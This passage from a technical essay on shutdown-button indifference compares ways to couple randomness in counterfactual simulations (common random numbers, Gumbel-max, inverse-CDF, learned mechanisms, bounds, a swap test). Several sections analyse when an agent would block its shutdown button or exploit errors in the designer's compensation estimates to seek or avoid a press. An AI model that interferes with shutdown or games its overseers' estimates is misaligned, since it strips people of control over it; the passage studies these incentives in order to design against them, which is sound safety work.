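All three methods estimate the same number, 0. Feeding the same random numbers to both branches is called common random numbers, and in a simulator it can be as simple as starting both runs from the same random seed. However, both runs must use each number for the same purpose. If the branch with a press draws one extra number to decide how long the shutdown takes, every later draw shifts by one place and the weather in the two branches no longer matches. Giving each source of chance its own sequence of numbers prevents this.

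Shared noise saves more samples when the branches are more alike. The two language models in the earlier example give the good answer with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5. With separate noise, the variance of the difference between their scores is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. With shared noise, the scores differ in only a tenth of cases and the variance is 0.09, so the experimenter needs less than a fifth as many samples. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared two small Llama models on computer science questions, shared noise reduced the number of samples by 40 per cent for an estimation error of about 0.034. The savings were largest for closely related models, such as a model and its compressed copy. Very different models had almost uncorrelated scores, and sharing the noise made hardly any difference.

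Shared noise is not available for a real button, because nobody can run the same events both with and without a press. It is also unnecessary if the designer has learned two value estimates, one predicting U_N without a press and the other predicting U_S with one. The compensation C(h) is then the difference between the two predictions, and neither depends on the other branch's noise. The corrective rewards of Armstrong and O'Rourke and of Holtman are differences of this kind.

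### Replaying recorded runs when the model is wrong

Inferring the noise of recorded runs and replaying them gives the same average as simulating new runs if the model is right. Buesing and colleagues recommend this method for models whose mechanisms are right but whose noise distribution is wrong.

For example, the fault in the machine occurs in 20 per cent of runs, so E[Y_0] is 8. Suppose the operator presses at random and the designer's model has a fault rate of 10 per cent. New runs generated by this model average 9. If a mechanic reports the machine's condition after each recorded run, replaying those runs gives the correct 8, because the records reflect the true fault rate.

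Weaker evidence corrects only part of the error. Suppose a warning light replaces the mechanic and is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the machine has the fault. The model's 10 per cent prior probability of a fault rises to 50 per cent when the light is on and falls to 1.2 per cent when it is off. The light is on in 26 per cent of runs, so the inferred fault rate averages 13.9 per cent and the estimate of E[Y_0] is about 8.6.

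Buesing and colleagues found the same pattern in their box-pushing puzzle. The error in predicting a policy's performance fell as they let the inference use more steps of each recorded game, from 0 to 50. They also tried importance sampling, which reweights the recorded games by how likely the new policy was to produce them, instead of replaying them. Its relative error was above 0.8 for all three policies they tested, because the recorded player had moved at random and its games were very different from theirs. In a further experiment, policies trained on replays of inferred puzzles did better than policies trained on puzzles the model had generated from scratch.

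Replaying can't correct a wrong mechanism. If a faulty machine still earns 5 in the model, the estimate from the mechanic's reports is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. The method also assumes that there are no further hidden common causes and that the inference is accurate. Buesing and colleagues say that accurate inference is probably the most restrictive assumption.

### How sampling error reaches behaviour

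The variance discussed so far is a problem for the designer, but it also affects the agent's behaviour when the agent uses noisy estimates to choose between options.

Suppose two plans are equally good, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The agent picks the plan with the higher estimate. On average, that estimate overstates the plan's value by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ:

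1. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them.
2. The average of the two estimates is correct on average, so the overstatement is half the expected gap.
3. The difference between the errors has a standard deviation of σ√2, and the size of a normal error averages √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected gap is therefore 2σ/√π.

If the two errors are identical, the gap is zero and the agent overstates nothing.

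Sampling error does no harm when two plans are equally good, but it can easily hide a small difference between them. An indifferent agent is supposed to leave its button alone even if interfering would lose it only a trivial amount. Suppose the agent receives the per-trajectory compensation, so its total is Y_0(u) with or without a press, and blocking the button would lose it 0.1. If it estimates each plan from 100 separate runs with outcomes of 0 or 10, σ is 0.5, and blocking looks better about 44 per cent of the time. With 10,000 runs per plan, this falls to 8 per cent. If the agent instead simulates both plans with the same noise, blocking comes out exactly 0.1 worse in every pair of runs, so the agent never does it. The per-trajectory compensation therefore has a practical advantage over a correct average, although both create the same incentives. An average compensation leaves the variation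 in Y_1 in the total, so the noise in the two plans' results may not cancel in each pair of runs.

Errors in the compensation can be worse, because an agent may exploit them. Suppose a designer estimates C in advance for each of several histories, using 200 independent pairs of runs per history, which gives a standard error of 0.5. The histories are equally good and each ends in a press. An agent that knows the true values and can see the designer's estimates will steer towards the history where the error is most in its favour. It gains 0.28 on average with two histories to choose from, and about 0.77 with ten.

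Using the same random numbers for every history removes this gain if it makes all the errors equal. The compensation could still be too high everywhere, and the agent would then want a press in any history. A safer remedy is to estimate C afresh after each press. The agent can't know the error in advance, and such errors average to zero.

### Lines, races and learned mechanisms

The designer of a simulator must choose how it turns random numbers into outcomes. One option is inverse-CDF sampling, the earlier mechanism that divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments. It is named after the cumulative distribution function, which adds up the segments' lengths. If the segments run from the worst outcome to the best in both branches, no other coupling gives a lower variance for Y_0 − Y_1. If they run in another order, the variance can be higher than with independent noise.

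Gumbel-max sampling, which Oberst and Sontag proposed as a causal mechanism, needs no order. It works like a race. Each possible outcome i gets its own random number u_i between 0 and 1 and finishes at time −ln(u_i)/p_i, where p_i is its probability. The outcome with the shortest time occurs, and this is outcome i with probability exactly p_i. (The usual version takes logarithms, adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to ln p_i and choosing the highest total. The winner is the same.)

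To replay the race with the button set the other way, the simulator keeps every u_i and replaces the probabilities p_i with the new ones, q_i. This divides outcome i's time by q_i/p_i. If i won the first race, j can overtake it only if q_j/p_j is greater than q_i/p_i. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability.

In the example with four states, removing the press leaves the probability of state 2 at 0.25, lowers that of state 3 from 0.30 to 0.25, and raises that of state 4 from 0.20 to 0.50. A run that ended in state 2 could therefore have ended in state 4 without the press, but not in state 3. The race formula gives a 77 per cent chance that it would still have ended in state 2 and a 23 per cent chance that it would have ended in state 4. With the values used earlier, the compensation after state 2 is 0.92, whereas the two orders of the line gave 10 and 4. After states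 1, 3 and 4 it is 4.24, 8.03 and 4. The average over all four states is still 4.5.

Stability doesn't rule out every odd result. Lally and colleagues describe a system that could have moved to states 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and moved to state 1. They ask where it would have gone from a different starting point, with probabilities 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Gumbel-max raises the probability of state 2 from 0.6 to 0.65, even though state 2 was possible in the actual run and didn't occur. They propose a further assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, under which observing that a possible outcome didn't occur can't raise its probability in the replay. This keeps the probability of state 2 at 0.6. Without any assumptions, it could be anything from 0 to 1.

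Lorberbom and colleagues train a neural network to find a mechanism that keeps the required outcome probabilities and minimises a chosen loss, such as the variance of the difference in reward. Their main design first draws one of 20 hidden categories, independently of the input. The network assigns each category its own outcome probabilities, which must average to the required ones, and a Gumbel-max race then determines the outcome. Both branches share the category and the race's random numbers, so training can reduce the variance by adjusting which outcomes are paired in each category. With only one category, the design is ordinary Gumbel-max.

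They measured the variance of the difference in reward in four settings. In the first two, the reward rises steadily with the outcome number, and either both branches have random probabilities or one branch has the other's probabilities in reverse order. In the last two, one branch favours high-numbered outcomes and the other favours low-numbered ones.

| | Steady reward, random probabilities | Steady reward, mirrored probabilities | Random increasing reward | Reward in no order |
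|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 16.51 | 21.34 | 2.73 | 0.83 |
| Gumbel-max | 14.02 | 18.84 | 2.46 | 0.50 |
| Inverse-CDF | 8.14 | 12.59 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Learned mechanism | 8.76 | 13.47 | 2.00 | 0.21 |
| Best coupling for each pair | 8.14 | 12.59 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

Inverse-CDF sampling matches the best coupling in the first three columns, where a higher-numbered outcome is always better. It does worse than independent noise in the last column. The learned mechanism is the best practical option in the last column but is far from the best in the third. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, where the value of each patient state was random, the learned mechanisms had lower variance than all the fixed ones.

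### Why no mechanism is best for every pair

Another way to compare mechanisms is to ask how often the two branches have the same outcome. Take three outcomes with probabilities p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in one branch and q = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) in the other. The best coupling matches outcome i with the smaller of its two probabilities, for a total of 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9. For Gumbel-max, Lorberbom and colleagues derive the probability that both branches have outcome i. It is 1 divided by the sum, over all outcomes j, of the larger of p_j/p_i and q_j/q_i:

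- for outcome 1, 1/(1 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 0.455;
- for outcome 2, 1/(2.5 + 1 + 1.5) = 0.2;
- for outcome 3, 1/(2.5 + 1.5 + 1) = 0.2.

| Mechanism | Chance of the same outcome |
|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.37 |
| Inverse-CDF, order 2, 1, 3 | 0.80 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.855 |
| Inverse-CDF, order 1, 2, 3 | 0.90 |
| Best coupling | 0.90 |

Gumbel-max loses matches on outcome 1. That outcome has the same probability in both branches, but outcome 3 is more probable in the second, so the same noise sometimes selects outcome 1 in the first branch and outcome 3 in the second.

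Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no mechanism reaches the best coupling for every pair of distributions. Three distributions are enough to show it: (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). Any two of them share one outcome, which has probability 1/2 in both, so the best coupling would match them half the time. If a mechanism gives outcome 1 for the first two distributions at some value of the noise, the third can't match either of them, because it never gives outcome 1. The same holds for the other pairs, so each value of the noise can produce at most one match. The three matching probabilities add up to no more than 1, so at least one of them is 1/3 or less.

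This is a case of a general limit. The total variation distance D between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. Under the best coupling, the two samples match with probability 1 − D. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, give a short proof that a mechanism that uses only one distribution at a time can't guarantee a matching probability above (1 − D)/(1 + D), a result that goes back to *Optimality of Correlated Sampling Strategies* (2016). At D = 0.1, this bound is 0.818, while the best coupling achieves 0.9. They also show that Gumbel-max always achieves at least this bound and often does better. For (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), it equals the best coupling, with a matching probability of 2/3.

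The best coupling has to use both distributions. In the example, it draws an outcome from p and keeps it with probability q_i/p_i, or always if that ratio is 1 or more. If it rejects the outcome, it draws again from the outcomes whose probability has risen. A third of the cases with outcome 2 therefore turn into outcome 3, and nothing else changes. A designer who simulates the branches with and without a press side by side can do this because both distributions are available at every step, but a causal mechanism can't, because it has to turn noise into an outcome without access to the distribution used in a later comparison.

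Daliri and colleagues describe a practical use for a mechanism with this limitation. Some systems speed up a large language model by having a small one guess the next word. If the two use the best coupling, replacing the small model changes the text the large one produces. With Gumbel-max and a fixed random seed, the text stays the same whichever small model makes the guesses.

### Choosing a mechanism for estimates

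If the compensation depends only on averages, the designer can choose a mechanism by its variance and how much computation it needs. The mechanism doesn't have to match how chance works in the real world.

Few mechanisms do better than inverse-CDF sampling when the outcomes have a natural order from bad to good, as with the number of cars a factory makes. Gumbel-max is a sensible default for outcomes without such an order, because it takes little compute and matches outcomes at least half as often as the best coupling. A learned mechanism is worth training mainly when each simulated run takes a lot of compute. In the first column of the table of variances, Gumbel-max would need 60 per cent more runs than the learned mechanism for the same accuracy, but Lorberbom and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps to get that advantage. The advantage is also most reliable near the distributions used in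 training. When they trained on a narrow range of distributions, the learned mechanism came close to the best possible matching, but on a very wide range it did no better than Gumbel-max.

A pilot of a few hundred pairs under each candidate mechanism would show which has the lowest variance for the given simulator. It would also show whether the covariance is negative, in which case the designer should use independent noise.

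### When the pairing itself matters

Some objectives, such as a compensation with a cut-off at zero or a penalty for harm, depend on the joint distribution of Y_0 and Y_1. So do most statements about what would have happened in a particular run. In these cases, choosing a mechanism for its low variance makes no sense, because changing the mechanism changes the answer as well as the variance.

If the chance events come from a simulator or a language model, the designer can read the mechanism from the sampling code. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, implements Gumbel-max. Hail and machine faults have no such code. The designer can often avoid having to know the mechanism by making the objective additive. Otherwise the mechanism is an assumption that no experiment on the button can test, and the designer has to defend it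 or report the range of answers that other mechanisms would give.

Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *TACC*, propose a defence based on the type of variable. For outcomes without an order, such as which loan a bank offers, they use Gumbel-max. For ordered outcomes, such as a credit-risk tier, they assume the tier depends on which of a series of thresholds a single hidden score crosses. Both branches share the random part of that score, which amounts to inverse-CDF sampling with the tiers in their natural order.

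They tested this on simulated systems with known equations, so they could calculate the true counterfactuals. For one system with a risk tier, they fitted one model that respected the order and another that ignored it. The errors below are total variation distances from the true probabilities.

| | Error in outcome probabilities | Error in counterfactual probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Order respected | 0.028 | 0.031 |
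| Order ignored | 0.039 | 0.275 |

The two models fit the data almost equally well, but the wrong one has nine times the counterfactual error. As the number of samples rose from 100 to 1,000, its predictions under intervention kept improving, but its counterfactual error levelled off at between 0.21 and 0.24. Its uncertainty estimates did not reveal the error either. In another system, its 90 per cent intervals contained the true counterfactual probability only 51 per cent of the time.

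The model that ignores the order can even fit the data better. On real census records that included people's level of education, it predicted held-out data slightly better than the ordered model did. Its counterfactuals were 0.38 away from the ordered model's, and nobody knows which were closer to the truth.

The defence also requires knowing how the order arises. In some of the random systems, the outcome advanced through a series of stages, with a separate chance event at each. In those systems, respecting the order through a single hidden score gave an error of 0.139, compared with 0.067 for ignoring the order. A designer who wants to treat damage to a machine as minor, serious or total would therefore have to argue that one hidden severity decides the level, rather than a series of separate failures, because the order of the categories alone doesn't justify using a single score.

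Sinnott and colleagues present their results as a reply to Lorberbom and colleagues, and argue that an objective such as low variance is not enough to justify a mechanism. This is right for claims about individual runs, but it isn't an objection to choosing a mechanism for its low variance when only the average matters.

### Reporting the range

If no defence is convincing, the designer can report bounds over all mechanisms with the right probabilities. For the cut-off compensation with outcomes of 0 and 10, the agent's gain from a press is between 0 and 5. Bounds are often this wide. In two of the systems Sinnott and colleagues studied, the bounds on a counterfactual probability were 0.58 and 0.71 wide on average, even when calculated from the true outcome probabilities.

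Until recently, exact bounds were also hard to compute for processes with many steps, because the calculation grew exponentially with the number of states and actions. In 2025, Lally and colleagues replaced this calculation with explicit formulas. Their program constructed the counterfactual model for a simulated grid world in 0.26 seconds, compared with 56 seconds for Gumbel-max, which estimates its probabilities by sampling. For a much larger model of sepsis treatment, their program took 688 seconds and Gumbel-max took 2,940.

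They then used the bounds to find the policy that would have done best in recorded runs if the mechanism were as unfavourable as possible, and compared it with the policy that looks best under Gumbel-max. The table shows the average reward under the worst compatible mechanism.

| | Policy chosen with bounds | Policy chosen with Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, fairly predictable | 346 | 304 |
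| Grid world, less predictable | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | −99 | −221 |

The direction of these differences is expected, because a policy chosen for its worst case should do well in the worst case. Their size shows how much a conclusion about single runs can depend on the choice of Gumbel-max. In one recorded sepsis run that ended badly, however, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average over a sample of compatible mechanisms.

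In 2026, Lally and colleagues extended the bounds to models with estimated probabilities and looked for the fewest changes to an agent's actions that would have let a run reach a given reward. For a run that ended in a fire, changing one action was enough to avoid the fire in most of the counterfactual runs, but the agent needed two changes to reach its goal in over 60 per cent of them. Gumbel-max often underestimated the number of changes needed. The bounds are cautious because they treat each transition separately and can combine probabilities that no single mechanism would produce together.

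### The swap test

A designer can check whether a compensation depends on the pairing without knowing the true mechanism:

1. Replace the simulator's mechanism with another that gives the same outcome probabilities for each setting of the button.
2. Calculate the average compensation over many pressed runs under each mechanism, with its standard error.
3. See whether the two averages differ by more than sampling error can explain.

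Suppose the outcomes are again 0 and 10, presses are random, and there are 10,000 pressed runs. With identical noise, the plain difference Y_0 − Y_1 is 0 in every run. With independent noise, it averages 0 with a standard error of 0.07, so a result such as 0.05 is within sampling error. With the cut-off at zero, the average compensation rises from 0 under identical noise to about 2.5 under independent noise, with a standard error of 0.04. Even 100 runs would be enough to detect a change of that size.

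Corvelo Benz and colleagues in effect ran this test on language models when they compared separate with shared noise. Differences in average score passed the test, but win rates failed it. Sharing the noise made ties 24 per cent more common between a Llama model and its compressed copy, which may be one reason win rates failed.

Swapping the noise mechanism only once can miss a problem. Suppose one mechanism uses independent noise, and the other uses identical noise in half of all runs and opposite noise in the rest. Under both, Y_0 = 10 and Y_1 = 0 occur together in a quarter of runs, so the cut-off compensation averages 2.5. A better test compares extremes, such as inverse-CDF sampling with the outcomes in the same order in both branches and then in opposite orders. If the compensation has a formula simple enough to write down, checking directly that it is additive is more reliable than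 any simulation.

The designer should also run the test on the average of whatever the agent maximises. In the earlier example of a risk-averse agent, the compensation is this run's Y_0(u) minus a fixed 3, so the variation in Y_1 stays in the total. This compensation has the same average under every pairing, but the average of √T after a press rises from 2.68 to 3.13 when the pairing changes from one where the branches do well together to one where each does well when the other does badly. The compensation alone would pass the test, even though the agent would switch from avoiding the press to seeking it.

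If the average changes, the formula may not be the cause, because an operator who senses the noise can make even a plain difference fail, as in an earlier example. The designer can check by repeating the test with random presses. If the average then stays the same, the problem is in how the model connects the operator's decision to the outcomes, and an experiment that blocks some real presses can show which mechanism to use. If the average still changes, the formula depends on the joint distribution of Y_0 and Y_1, which no experiment on the button can determine.
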